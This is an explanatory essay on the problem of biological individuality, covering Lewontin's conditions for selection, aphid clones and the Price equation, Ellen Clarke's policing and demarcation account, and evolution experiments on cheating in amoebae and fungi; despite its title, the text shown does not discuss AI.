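# Biological individuals as units that can undergo selection, and what would make AI collectives such units

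## Natural selection and the problem of counting individuals

A biological individual is a living unit that biologists can count as one. It comes into existence, survives for a time and may leave offspring. A dog is clearly one individual, but it is harder to say whether a grove of trees that share one root system is one or many, or a hive in which almost none of the bees breed. Evolutionary biologists need to count individuals because the theory of natural selection concerns which individuals leave more descendants than others. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what an individual is, and philosophers call this the problem of biological individuality. Many philosophers use "organism" and "biological individual" for the same thing, as the sections below do when discussing rival definitions.

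### What natural selection requires

Darwin described natural selection as a struggle for existence among organisms. The biologist Richard Lewontin later stripped the argument down to its logic, in what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

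- Variation: the members of a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

While all three hold, the population will evolve. A common shorthand for the three is heritable variance in fitness, which means that things of one kind differ in survival or reproduction and pass those differences on to their descendants.

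In one of Lewontin's examples, two strains of bacteria grow in a broth with more food than they can use, and they divide at different speeds. If each strain starts with a single cell, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after two hours the first has 64 cells and the second has 16. The faster strain has grown from half of the population to 80%, although no cell has starved or taken food from another. Lewontin's argument therefore doesn't depend on competition for scarce resources, though such competition is common in nature.

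Natural selection needs heredity. If daughter cells did not resemble their mothers, and every new cell had an even chance of being fast or slow, the fast cells would still leave more daughters. But half of those daughters would be slow, so the fast type would not become more common from one generation to the next. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and noted that a population would evolve whether the resemblance between parents and offspring came from genes, other material in the cell or culture.

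### Selection among parts and between wholes

Because the three conditions are not specific to organisms, Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. He applied the conditions to molecules, cells, populations and species. Biologists therefore speak of levels of selection, where a level is the kind of unit (gene, cell, organism or group) whose heritable differences in success produce the evolutionary change.

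Because living things contain other living things, selection can act at two levels at once. Selection among an animal's cells, for example, favours tumour cells, which divide faster than their neighbours, pass this trait to their descendants and crowd out normal cells. Selection among animals works against tumours, because an animal that carries one may die before it breeds.

Lewontin described a similar conflict in the fungus *Aspergillus*. A mutant particle in the cell fluid multiplies at the expense of the normal particle, so it gains ground within a fungus that holds both kinds. But a fungus with only the mutant kind dies. The two pressures balance, and the mixed state persists. In house mice, he found selection acting on certain gene variants at three levels. When a male carries one copy of such a variant, more than half of his successful sperm carry it, but mice with two copies die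 or are sterile. Variants that cause sterility can also spread throughout a small population and extinguish it.

These cases show that the logic applies in practice below the level of the organism. But Lewontin found almost no direct verification, from experiments or field observation, for most of the claims biologists were then making about selection on units other than the individual.

### Aspen, strawberry and the trouble with offspring

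To measure fitness, biologists count offspring, which requires knowing when a new individual has appeared. In *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke (2010) argued that ideas such as "generation" and "trait" also make sense only once a biologist has decided what the individuals are. This decision is easy for dogs or people but often difficult for plants.

Quaking aspens are the standard example of why individuals are hard to count. A forest of hundreds or thousands of aspen trees, scattered over many acres, can grow from a single root system. Botanists call each tree-like unit a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet, so a forest may contain thousands of ramets but only one genet.

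In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) gave an argument that makes it look natural to count an aspen grove as one individual, although common sense favours counting the trunks. An oak also has many growing branches, joined by wood, and nobody counts them as separate trees. The aspen differs from the oak in its shape and in having its connections hidden underground, but neither difference seems a good reason to count differently. Connection is not a safe guide either, since, as Clarke noted, animals and subsidence have often broken up the roots in older groves.

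A strawberry plant sends out a runner, a thin stem along the ground, and a new plant with its own roots grows at the end of it. The runner breaks easily, and the two plants then live apart. But the process is much the same as in the aspen, so anyone who regards a new aspen trunk as growth has some reason to regard a new strawberry plant as growth too. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen extended this reasoning to dandelions, which can make seeds without fertilization. He proposed that all the plants descended through such seeds from one fertilization are parts of a single scattered individual, comparable to a huge tree without a trunk.

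Godfrey-Smith rejected the principle behind this proposal. If a new individual must be genetically new, then a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced, and a population of bacteria could hardly evolve by reproducing, yet bacteria do evolve. He made the same point about strawberries. If the plants vary, if some produce more new plants than others, and if they pass on their differences through their runners, then they meet the conditions for natural selection. This shows that strawberry plants can be units of selection under those conditions, but not that they are the only ones. Richard Dawkins pointed to a smaller candidate, the cell. A runner is many cells thick, so a parent plant that has acquired mutations can pass several genetically distinct lines of cells to the new plant at once, and in that case, according to Dawkins, the cells are the competitors rather than the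 plants.

### Two definitions and one population of aphids

Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, used aphids to show that these disputes affect what a biologist will measure. Female aphids produce daughters asexually all summer and reproduce sexually only once, at the end of the season. Two definitions of the organism give very different accounts of that summer.

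Under the sexual definition, an organism is everything that develops by mitosis (ordinary cell division, which yields two copies of a cell) from one fertilized egg. All reproduction then involves two parents, and whatever happens between one fertilization and the next is growth or fragmentation. Under the bottleneck definition, an organism is everything that develops by mitosis from a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to one or a few cells before a full-sized body grows again. Fertilization always passes through a single cell, so all sexual reproduction counts as reproduction under this definition, as do some cases without sex.

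Under both definitions, a strawberry plant and the plants that grow from its runners are one organism, because a runner has too many cells to be a bottleneck and involves no fertilization. The definitions give different counts for aphids. Each summer daughter develops from a single unfertilized cell, which is a bottleneck without sex. Suppose that one fertilized egg in spring has led to 5,000 aphids by August. The sexual definition gives one organism in 5,000 pieces, and the bottleneck definition gives 5,000 organisms. Janzen preferred the first count. He thought it explained the traits of aphids better, and he saw no important difference between making a second aphid and growing one aphid to twice the size.

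### How a wrong count produces a wrong forecast

Clarke's example starts with a clone, all the aphids descended asexually from one fertilized egg. At the beginning of the summer, every member carries a gene variant called A1. A mutation then produces another variant, A2, in one insect. Insects with A2 leave more daughters, which inherit it. By the end of the summer, 20% of the clone carries A1 and 80% carries A2.

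A biologist who counts only clones will miss this, because she treats each clone as one individual and assumes that no selection happens inside an individual. She recorded an A1 clone in the spring, so she expects nearly all its offspring next year to be A1 clones. But the eggs that start those clones come from the autumn population. If the eggs are a fair sample of that population, and if we ignore the other parent's contribution, only about 20 in every 100 will carry A1. Selection within the clone has weakened the resemblance between parent and offspring clones, and that resemblance is one of Lewontin's three conditions.

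The size and direction of her error depend on what is happening between clones. Clarke assumed that selection between clones and selection within them act in opposite directions. In an invented example, 50 clones are all A1 in spring and 50 are all A2. Each A1 clone leaves three daughter clones, and each A2 clone leaves one. The clone-counter therefore forecasts that A1 clones will rise from 50% to 75% of the total (150 out of 200). But if selection among the insects has meanwhile reduced A1 to 20% within the clones that began with it, only 30 of those 150 daughters carry A1, and its true share has fallen to 15%.

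An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the share of A1 in a clone, w is the number of daughter clones it leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much w and z vary together, and E is the average over all clones. The first term is the change due to selection between clones, and the second is the change that occurs because daughter clones differ from their parents (Δz). In the invented case the first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.60, so A1 falls from 0.50 to 0.15. The clone-counter used only the first term. If selection among the insects had been weaker, bringing A1 down only to 90%, her forecast would have had the right direction but would have been too high, at 75% instead of 67.5%. If both levels had favoured A2, she would have forecast too little change.

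Price's equation holds however one groups the insects, so she could have kept counting clones if she had also measured what happened inside them. One might therefore argue that her real mistake was to assume that clones are uniform. In practice, though, treating something as an individual means deciding that selection among its parts can be ignored, and for aphids that decision looks unsafe. *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a 'super-organism'* (Loxdale 2008) points out that Janzen's view depends on the members of a clone being genetically identical, and Clarke cited the paper for her judgement that they are not.

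Cells inevitably diverge genetically as they copy their DNA. Godfrey-Smith roughly estimated by how much in the human body. With about 3 errors per 10 billion DNA letters at each division, and about 6 billion letters in a cell, each division introduces 1.8 new mutations on average. Two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would then differ in about 144 places (1.8 × 40 × 2), mostly in DNA that does not code for proteins. Counting individuals by bottlenecks can therefore also fail, because a body that began as one cell does not stay genetically uniform.

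Clarke argued that biologists could not avoid the difficulty by counting genes, because they would still have to take their samples from individuals, sample each one only once, and know how long a generation lasts. Two samples taken a few decades apart may show no change in a tree that lives for centuries, but would miss many rises and falls in a short-lived insect.

### At least fifteen definitions

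Sex and bottlenecks are only two of the proposals. Clarke examined 13 candidate definitions in 2010, and in 2013 she put the number at 15 or more. Some are based on how a thing begins or reproduces. Others require the parts that found the next generation (the germ) to be separate from the parts that do not (the soma). Still others are based on physical boundaries, immune response, cooperation among the parts, or adaptations that belong to the whole.

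The choice among these definitions matters because they pick out different things. Clarke tested several of them on real cases, with the results below. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish, but biologists usually class it as a colony of many small animals.

| Definition | Puppy | Aspen grove | Honeybee colony | Portuguese man o' war | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
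| Bottleneck | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germ and soma | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical boundaries | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immune response | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptations | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clarke called the analysis rough and ready, and several verdicts are open to argument. For example, the bee colony passes the bottleneck test only if a founding group that is small compared with the full colony counts as a bottleneck. Still, only the puppy passes every test, which helps explain why people who think mostly about dogs and humans see no problem with counting individuals. A lobster's claw, which almost nobody would call an individual, passes the tests for boundaries and adaptations.

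The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* describes two alternatives to counting offspring. One measures success by the energy a living system controls, and the other by how long a lineage is likely to persist. These may suit communities of several species, which do not obviously have offspring, but they still require a decision about which system or lineage to follow.

Biologists also cannot settle the matter by agreeing to count only familiar organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Biological Notion of Individual* notes that this policy will give misleading predictions wherever groups or genes are also under selection. The right count depends on where heritable differences in success occur, which varies from one form of life to another. Clarke identifies individuals by the mechanisms that restrain selection among their parts or sustain selection between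 the wholes, while Godfrey-Smith grades collectives by how they reproduce. Both try to explain what makes something a unit worth counting, which is the question the aphid example raises.

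## The view that an individual is whatever can be selected at its own level

Clarke answers the aphid problem by asking where selection can act, rather than whether sex or a bottleneck makes an individual. A biologist should count insects if selection can act among the insects in a clone, and clones if it can act only among whole clones. On this view, an individual is a thing that can undergo natural selection at its own level, and particular mechanisms give it this capacity. Clarke argued for the view in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* and at book length in *The Units of Life* (2025). The philosopher John Dupré disagrees with her on several points, but in his review of the book, *Ellen Clarke, The Units of Life* (2026), he judged that most philosophers of biology probably share her conviction that evolution is the right guide to individuality.

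### Bottlenecks and germ lines do the same job

The argument starts from the bottleneck definition. Dawkins argued that beginning as one cell matters because it makes a body's cells genetically alike, since they all copy their DNA from one template. Selection needs differences, so if the cells are all alike, there is no mutant among them to spread at the body's expense, as a tumour does.

But mutation continues after the one-celled stage, and Godfrey-Smith's estimate for human cells shows that a body soon stops being genetically uniform. A bottleneck therefore only reduces the problem that was supposed to justify defining individuals by bottlenecks. Some biologists prefer to define individuals by germ-soma separation. They use this criterion to distinguish the alga *Volvox carteri*, which has specialized germ cells, from its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*.

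Biologists and philosophers disagree about how this separation works. According to the biologist Leo Buss, it prevents mutations in body cells from reaching the offspring. Godfrey-Smith stressed that a cell's position in the embryo, rather than its own character, determines whether it joins the germ line, so a cell cannot get there by outcompeting others. The biologist Richard Michod held that body cells no longer have any real fitness of their own. On all three accounts, the separation leaves less scope for selection among the cells, as a bottleneck also does.

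Clarke concluded that individuals should be defined by a function, which she called policing, rather than by the particular mechanisms that perform it. She defined a policing mechanism as "any mechanism that inhibits the capacity of an object to undergo within-object selection". Bottlenecks and germ lines both perform this function. The biologist John Maynard Smith had argued with Buss over which of the two mattered more when groups of cells first became individuals, and Clarke's 2013 paper treats that dispute as redundant.

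Philosophers call a property multiply realizable when different physical arrangements can produce it. Insects, molluscs and owls, for example, all have eyes, but with very different structures. Clarke expected the same variety in policing. Her list of candidates includes the fair sorting of chromosomes into eggs and sperm, the self-destruction of mutated cells, and worker bees' habit of eating one another's eggs. If individuals are defined by what such mechanisms do, any of these can help make an individual, but none is required. A plant with no germ line and no single-celled stage may still qualify if something else restrains its cells.

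### Why a muscle cell is not an organism

Several biologists had already defined individuals by the absence of conflict inside them. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, for instance, held that a group can have adaptations of its own only if no selection remains within it. Clarke thought every such definition must fail because it describes only what an individual lacks.

Her counterexample is a human muscle cell. It contains genes and other parts that could in principle compete, and has ample means of stopping them from doing so. If internal harmony were enough to make something an organism, a muscle cell would be one. But a biologist who wants to know how humans are evolving learns nothing by counting muscle cells, because growing more of them is not the same as leaving more descendants. The body has suppressed the cell's ability to take part in selection. An individual must therefore also have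 the capacity to undergo selection at its own level.

Cancer complicates the example, because a tumour cell has escaped some of the body's controls. Clarke made an exception for cancers that spread between animals, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, but not for ordinary cancers, because their cell lines usually die with the host. Clarke (2020), in *Is evolution fundamental when it comes to defining biological ontology?*, listed the devils' tumour beside the horse as an example of an evolutionary individual. Her verdict on ordinary cancers depends on the timescale. Selection does act among tumour cells within one patient, so a doctor who follows a tumour for a year has good reason to count cells, but a biologist who follows the species over many generations does not.

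### Demarcation and the full definition

The sexual definition does not fit the policing pattern, because fertilization does not obviously restrain a body's cells. Janzen valued sex because it puts genes into new combinations. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann had already suggested that the purpose of sex is to supply heritable variation. Selection can act on the differences among the offspring of sexual parents, which identical clones lack. Sex therefore strengthens selection between organisms rather than weakening selection inside them, as policing does.

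Clarke called a mechanism a demarcation mechanism if it "increases or maintains the capacity of an object to undergo between-object selection". Such mechanisms take many forms. A skin or cell wall stops the parts of different bodies from mixing, which keeps differences within each body smaller than differences between bodies. Insect colonies that attack their neighbours similarly prevent migration between colonies. Other examples are plants producing offspring with a different number of chromosomes from their own, and bacteria acquiring genes from other bacteria.

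An individuating mechanism is one that does either job, policing or demarcation. Clarke defined biological individuals as all and only the objects that have both kinds of mechanism. A muscle cell has policing but not demarcation, so it does not qualify. Clarke thought that ecosystems and the biosphere as a whole would probably lack demarcation even if they had adequate policing, because nothing guarantees that they belong to a population of the right sort.

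The partnership between *Medicago* plants and the bacteria in their root nodules shows what demarcation requires. The bacteria supply nitrogen and the plant supplies carbon, and each does much better with the other. A single plant may host ten or more strains. But the bacteria spread through the soil while the seeds travel above ground, so a seedling tends to pick up different strains from its parents. Clarke pointed out that a trait which succeeds only in one particular pairing of plant and bacterium will therefore be lost. Selection can favour good plants and good bacteria but not pairs of them, because the pairs do not last, so she counted the partners as separate individuals.

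Clarke gave two arguments for the definition. The first is that it reconciles the older definitions, each of which identified a real mechanism and erred only in requiring it. This will not persuade anyone who thought the older definitions were mistaken from the start. The second is that biologists count individuals to predict and explain how selection changes traits, so they must count at the levels where heritable differences in fitness can arise. Individuating mechanisms determine which levels those are. This argument is stronger because it does not rely on the older definitions, though it assumes that the reader wants the concept to study evolution.

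### Four ways to change the capacity for selection

Lewontin's three conditions indicate what an individuating mechanism has to alter. From them Clarke derived four ways in which a mechanism can raise or lower a collection's capacity for selection:

- It can change the amount of genetic variation. A bottleneck reduces variation among the cells of a body, and sex increases it among offspring.
- It can change how far genetic variation affects fitness. Some stretches of DNA, called transposons, can copy themselves into new places in the genome. Small RNA molecules silence them, so that a transposon no longer gains an advantage from being different.
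- It can change whether descendants inherit the variation or its effects. Where an animal has a separate germ line, a mutation in a skin cell does not reach the animal's offspring.
- It can change inheritance that does not run through the organism's genes. Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera*, and different strains have different effects on an aphid's chances of producing young. Mothers pass their strain on to their daughters.

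Clarke thought that people often overlook non-genetic inheritance. Two genetically identical aphids can still differ in a way that affects their success and that their daughters inherit, so a genetically uniform clone might not be a single individual. A single individual also need not be genetically uniform, since a mechanism can leave genetic differences in place but block their effects or their inheritance. Biologists therefore could not tell how many individuals there were from the insects' genes alone.

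### Capacity, and how to measure it

Under this definition, an individual must be capable of undergoing selection but need not be undergoing it now. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, defended this choice against two alternatives, one of which counts a thing as an individual only while selection is acting on it. If all the rabbits in a population happened to leave the same number of young one year, there would be no selection among them that year, but they would still be individuals. How much selection occurs depends partly on luck, the weather and the size of the population, none of which is a fact about the rabbit.

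One could instead identify individuals by whether selection acted on their ancestors. Complex adaptations are good evidence that it did, and this history helps explain how a thing came to be as it is. However, selection may have shaped a lineage that it can no longer act on separately. Biologists who model evolution usually want to predict what comes next, so they need to know what selection could still do. A working germ line helps them predict this because it limits what the body's cells can do in future as well as now.

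Clarke still wanted a number, partly because researchers compare lineages by inconsistent standards. Depending on what they require of a multicellular organism, they count anywhere from 7 to 25 separate origins of multicellular life. She proposed to measure the share of all selection that acts between groups:

share of selection between groups = |B| / (|B| + |W|)

B is the strength of selection between groups and W is its strength within them. The bars denote absolute value, so opposing pressures do not cancel. The share runs from 0, where all selection is within groups, to 1, where it is all between them.

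Price's equation is one way to calculate the two terms, though some biologists reject it for this purpose. In the invented aphid example, selection between clones changed the frequency of A1 by +0.25, and selection among the insects within clones changed it by −0.60. The between-clone share is 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29, so most of the selection took place among insects. In the milder version, where A1 fell only to 90% within the clones that began with it, selection among the insects changed its frequency by −0.075, and the share rises to 0.77. The clones need not have had different mechanisms in the two versions, since the advantage of A2 might only have been smaller. Clarke therefore treated the share as evidence of individuality rather than as its definition.

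The measure can also go badly wrong. Suppose tall giraffes eat more leaves and leave more offspring than short ones, and a biologist sorts them into a tall group and a short group that exist only on paper. Height does not vary within either group, so W is zero and the share is 1. By this measure, both groups are perfect individuals. Clarke's remedy was to count a difference between groups as group selection only where individuating mechanisms maintain it. Suppose instead that a hormone made giraffes stay together, and predators chose which herd to attack by its average height. A tall giraffe could not then escape the added risk of having short companions, and Clarke saw no objection to calling that group selection.

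The calculation is also limited to one trait at a time, whereas an animal seems to be an individual in every respect at once. Mechanisms reduce this problem. Germ-soma separation, for example, blocks fitness differences between cells whatever trait causes them. But mechanisms do not remove the problem, because different ones can put the individual's boundary in different places. A mother's gut bacteria may pass to her young at birth, and the young's immune systems may tolerate them, although the bacteria did not grow from the fertilized egg. Clarke favoured counting something as a part if at least one mechanism gives it some capacity to be selected along with the rest.

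Mules show that a list of familiar mechanisms is not enough either. A mule develops from one cell and has germ cells and an immune system, but it almost never has offspring. Clarke concluded that the capacity to undergo selection is itself necessary. This agrees with her definition as long as a "mechanism" is identified by its effect, because a mule's reproductive system does not sustain selection between mules and so does not demarcate them. It apparently follows that a mule is not an evolutionary individual, which will seem odd to people who count each mule as one animal, but less so to a biologist counting contributions to future generations.

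### How the first mechanisms could arise

Germ lines and egg-eating by workers are complicated traits that serve a whole body or colony. Biologists normally explain such traits as adaptations produced by selection on bodies or colonies. But on Clarke's account, these mechanisms are what enable a body or colony to undergo selection, so a germ line would have to exist before the process that created it. Prieto, who doubts that a thing must be an individual before selection can act on it, describes a similar chicken-and-egg problem for research on how individuality evolves in *Individuality and Selection Redux*.

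Clarke replied that the circle appears only if individuality is all or nothing. If a weak mechanism can give a group a weak capacity for selection, then a simple mechanism can come first, by accident. Her example is a population of cells:

1. The cells live separately, mix freely and compete with one another.
2. A mutation makes its bearer slightly sticky, so that it sometimes clings to other cells.
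3. Cells in a clump share part of their fate. Differences in success between cells shrink a little, and differences between clumps grow.
4. If life in a clump is an advantage, selection between clumps can favour a new trait that makes clumps more robust.
5. Selection between robust clumps is stronger, so it can favour more elaborate mechanisms in turn.

Stickiness helps to start selection between clumps without being a product of it. That selection can then produce a germ line, which was not needed at the start. This order of events is consistent, which is enough to answer the charge of circularity.

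Stickiness alone may not be enough to start the process, because clumps must also pass on their differences. If cells cling to whatever they meet, and clumps keep breaking up and re-forming at random, a successful clump has no offspring that resemble it. Stickiness is more likely to be enough if daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, because relatives then end up together and a piece that breaks off resembles the clump it came from. Clarke left open the possibility that features of the surroundings could also play this role early on, if they are stable enough for their effect to be heritable.

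Ryan's (2016) doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction*, argued that groups of cells can evolve towards individuality without prior selection between groups. Selection can favour a trait such as a narrower bottleneck because it serves the reproductive interests of the cells themselves. As a side effect, the trait reduces heritable differences in fitness among the cells and increases those among the groups they form. Ryan supported the argument with computer simulations, which can show that such a process is possible but not that any lineage followed it. If it did happen, quite complex mechanisms could evolve before selection between groups became important, and the objection would be weaker still.

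Biologists can still count individuals even if individuality comes in degrees. On Clarke's account, they should take measurements at every level where the capacity for selection is more than negligible, which will often be more than one level. The weaker a level's capacity, the smaller the error from leaving it out. In animals such as mammals, policing of the cells is usually so effective that a model of the population can omit them.

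### The levels problem and the life problem

Policing makes sense only for something whose parts could compete. Clarke adopted Godfrey-Smith's distinction between collectives, which arose when smaller individuals joined together, and simples, which are the lowest level of individual. An animal is a collective of cells, and some parts of those cells descend from free-living bacteria, but there has to be a lowest level somewhere. Godfrey-Smith treats bacterial cells as simples, while others prefer viruses, genes or simpler self-copying molecules.

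Clarke split the question of individuality in two. The levels problem is how to tell an individual from its parts and from a group of individuals. The life problem is how anything, at any level, comes to have heritable variance in fitness. Policing and demarcation, as she first defined them, deal with the levels problem. They help to explain why biologists should count the horse rather than its cells or its herd, but they do not explain what gave the earliest living things the capacity to undergo selection.

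A modest response restricts the definition to collectives and takes living parts for granted. Clarke also considered a bolder one, widening demarcation to include any mechanism that "positively grounds" an object's capacity to take part in selection between objects. Demarcation then covers whatever enables a simple thing to multiply, to resemble what it came from, and to vary in ways that affect its success. The thing might not need to reproduce fully, since growing and breaking up at a certain size could be enough. This account is thin, as Clarke conceded, and a complete one would have to explain the origin of life.

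The wider definition does not make clear how simples qualify. A simple has no competing parts and so has nothing to police, yet Clarke required every individual to have mechanisms of both kinds. Either simples are exempt from the policing requirement, or having nothing to police counts as meeting it. Her later definitions avoid this difficulty by requiring less. Both the 2016 paper and the 2020 chapter define an evolutionary individual as a collection of living parts that can respond, to some degree, to selection between such collections, and that has this capacity because of individuating mechanisms. The 2020 chapter adds the term "exclusive" for an individual that has the capacity only at its own level. An individual that is not exclusive may also be part of a larger one.

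### What *The Units of Life* adds

Dupré reports that in the book, Clarke calls the crucial capacity "evolutionary potential" and explains it as the capacity to found a new evolving lineage. An elephant and its gut bacteria do not found a lineage together, because a calf generally acquires its gut bacteria from its surroundings. The mitochondria in the elephant's cells, which were once free-living bacteria, are part of the individual because offspring inherit them along with the rest of the cell. Microbes that a mother regularly passes on at birth, or possibly in her milk, may also be part of the individual.

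The book also describes a "Goldilocks" individual, in which policing and demarcation are both perfect. Sexually reproducing animals sometimes come close. Most living things fall short in one or both respects, so evolutionary potential is a matter of degree.

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, shows how one individual can gradually become many. It covers about 43 hectares and may be 80,000 years old. When it consisted of a few connected trees, it was clearly a single evolutionary individual. Since then many connecting roots have probably decayed or broken, and the separated parts have diverged genetically, so they have gained some evolutionary potential of their own. Clarke thinks there is probably a point at which it makes sense to recognize several lineages. But her concept does not determine exactly where that point lies, and she leaves biologists to decide how much error they will tolerate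 in the details.

*The Units of Life* presents the division of life into separate chunks as an idealization, a useful simplification of something messier. According to the New Books Network's summary of the book, Clarke argues that biology can involve idealization and scientific choice without making individuals a matter of convention. The best case for her position is that biologists choose only how much error to accept. The error a given count produces depends on how far Pando's parts have diverged and how differently they reproduce. Dupré objects that a concept meant for counting should not allow so much latitude.

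### Whether policing and demarcation are separate roles

The same mechanism can both police and demarcate. A vertebrate's immune system polices the body when it destroys mutant cells. In the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, whose colonies spread over rocks and run into one another, an immune reaction can demarcate two colonies by stopping them from fusing. A bottleneck reduces variation among the cells of a body, and Clarke noted that it also helps keep traits heritable from one generation of bodies to the next. Ryan likewise listed bottlenecks among the traits that reduce heritable differences in fitness at one level and increase them at the level above.

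Some of this overlap follows from arithmetic. If four of eight cells divide fast and score 1, and the other four divide slowly and score 0, the variance of the whole set is 0.25. If each fast cell is paired with a slow one, every pair averages 0.5, so all the variance lies within pairs. If like cells are paired instead, all of it lies between pairs. As long as the total stays the same, anything that reduces variance within groups must increase it between groups. A bottleneck has this kind of effect because it fills each body with copies of a single founder.

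Other mechanisms have only one of these effects. When worker bees eat one another's eggs, they reduce differences in reproduction among workers but need not make colonies differ more. Sex makes offspring differ but does not restrain the cells inside them. The possibility that one mechanism has both effects is therefore no objection to Clarke, who defined the roles by their effects.

The relation between levels is more awkward for Clarke. She acknowledged that a mechanism that demarcates the parts will counteract the policing of the whole. *Buchnera* bacteria, for example, help to make each aphid a unit of selection, which makes the clone less of one. It seems to follow that policing a body amounts to suppressing demarcation among its cells, and that a single notion might cover both. An individual could then be defined as a thing whose parts are under control and which nothing larger controls.

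This simpler definition gives the right answer for the muscle cell, which the body controls, but the wrong one for the biosphere. No larger living thing controls the biosphere, but even if its parts were in perfect harmony, it could not undergo selection because there are no other biospheres. Besides being free from policing, an individual must therefore be one of several things of the same kind, and these must be able to differ in ways that their descendants inherit.

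The two quantities can also vary independently, as these examples show:

| | Little or no selection between such things | Substantial selection between such things |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no selection among the parts** | Muscle cell | Horse |
| **Substantial selection among the parts** | Giraffes that a biologist has grouped at random | Aphid clone in the invented example |

Clarke's measure, the share of selection that acts between groups, cannot always distinguish these cases. Groups with no selection inside them and very little between them score 1, the same as perfect individuals under strong selection. For muscle cells, with no selection at either level, the calculation is zero divided by zero. A biologist therefore needs to know how much selection is possible at each level as well as the share, and must check how a given mechanism affects selection at both levels before using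 that mechanism to count individuals.

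## How organisms limit competition inside and keep differences between

The bottleneck is the easiest of these mechanisms to check at both levels, because we can calculate its effect on each with simple arithmetic. Biologists have also tested it by letting amoebae and fungi evolve for many generations under conditions that undo it.

### The founding rule

Suppose that each new group starts from n founders, drawn at random from a large pool, and that every founder contributes an equal share of the finished group. The founders differ in some trait, such as how fast they divide, and their descendants inherit it exactly. Let V be the variance of the trait in the pool. A group's average is the average of n independent draws, so the variance between groups is V/n. Random sorting doesn't change the total variance, so the remainder, V(1 − 1/n), lies within groups.

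| Founders (n) | Share of variance between groups (1/n) | Share within groups (1 − 1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |

If each group has two founders, and half of the pool is fast (1) and half is slow (0), V is 0.25. A quarter of the groups will be all fast, a quarter all slow and half mixed, with averages of 1, 0 and 0.5. The variance of those averages is 0.125, which is half of V.

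Starting each group from one founder instead of ten therefore turns differences among its parts, on which selection could act, into differences between groups. This both limits competition inside each group and keeps groups distinct. It also improves inheritance. A group with ten founders from ten different parent groups keeps, on average, only a tenth of any one parent's advantage, while a group with a single founder from a uniform parent keeps all of it.

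Adding founders reduces the share of variance between groups less when the founders are related. If a group has n founders and the correlation between them is r, that share is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)r. Ten founders with a correlation of 0.5 therefore leave 55% of the variance between groups, compared with 10% for unrelated founders. This formula applies only at founding, because mutation later adds differences within the group.

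### Evolution experiments with amoebae and fungi

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as separate cells while it has food. When the cells starve, they gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a fruiting body. About 20% of the cells die forming a stalk that lifts the other 80%, which become spores. Cells descended from many founders can join one fruiting body, so a mutant can cheat by forming more than its share of the spores and leaving others to build the stalk.

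In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues published an experiment whose conditions favoured such mutants. They started 24 lines from one clone. In each of 31 rounds they plated a million thoroughly mixed spores, let the amoebae feed and form fruiting bodies, and collected the new spores. Because of the mixing, a new cheater usually had non-cheating neighbours to exploit. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the two were mixed. On average 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in the worst line 69% could not. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) described the design and sequenced the evolved lines in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*.

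Cheating is the most likely reason the mutants spread, but they might instead have been better at hunting bacteria, which amoebae do only as single cells. Walker and colleagues found 15 different mutations in a single gene, *grlG*, that some earlier evidence had linked to hunting. So they checked nine lines from a parallel experiment, in which researchers replated the amoebae every 48 hours, before fruiting bodies could form. Non-fruiting mutants increased little over 30 rounds, so whatever favoured them in the original lines probably acted during the multicellular stage.

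The 2011 experiment had no comparison group that evolved at high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, included one, using the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. This fungus grows as a network of filaments through which nuclei can travel, and neighbouring colonies can fuse. The researchers kept eight lines of an ordinary strain and eight of a mutant strain that cannot fuse, and transferred spores to fresh medium 31 times. They sowed the spores so densely (about 285,000 per square centimetre) that the young colonies touched almost at once. In the ordinary strain, these colonies merged into one body with a mixture of nuclei.

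Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, to about a third of the ancestor's on average, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not. Each of the eight lines contained types that produced few spores when grown alone. Most of these types outcompeted the ancestor when they started as a minority alongside it, mainly by reducing its spore production rather than by raising their own.

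The two treatments used different strains, which could have explained the result. To check, Bastiaans and colleagues grew three evolved types beside an ancestor they could not fuse with, and the types lost their advantage. They did no worse than the ancestor, even though two of them, when grown alone, produced about 64 and 7 times fewer spores than it did. They probably still benefited from enzymes their neighbours released or from the contents of dying cells.

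Spores are single cells, so both treatments passed through a one-celled stage at every transfer. This bottleneck was not enough to protect the fusing lines, because the descendants of different founders mixed again immediately afterwards. A rule about how many founders a body can have therefore has to count everything that ends up in the body, including what joins by fusion.

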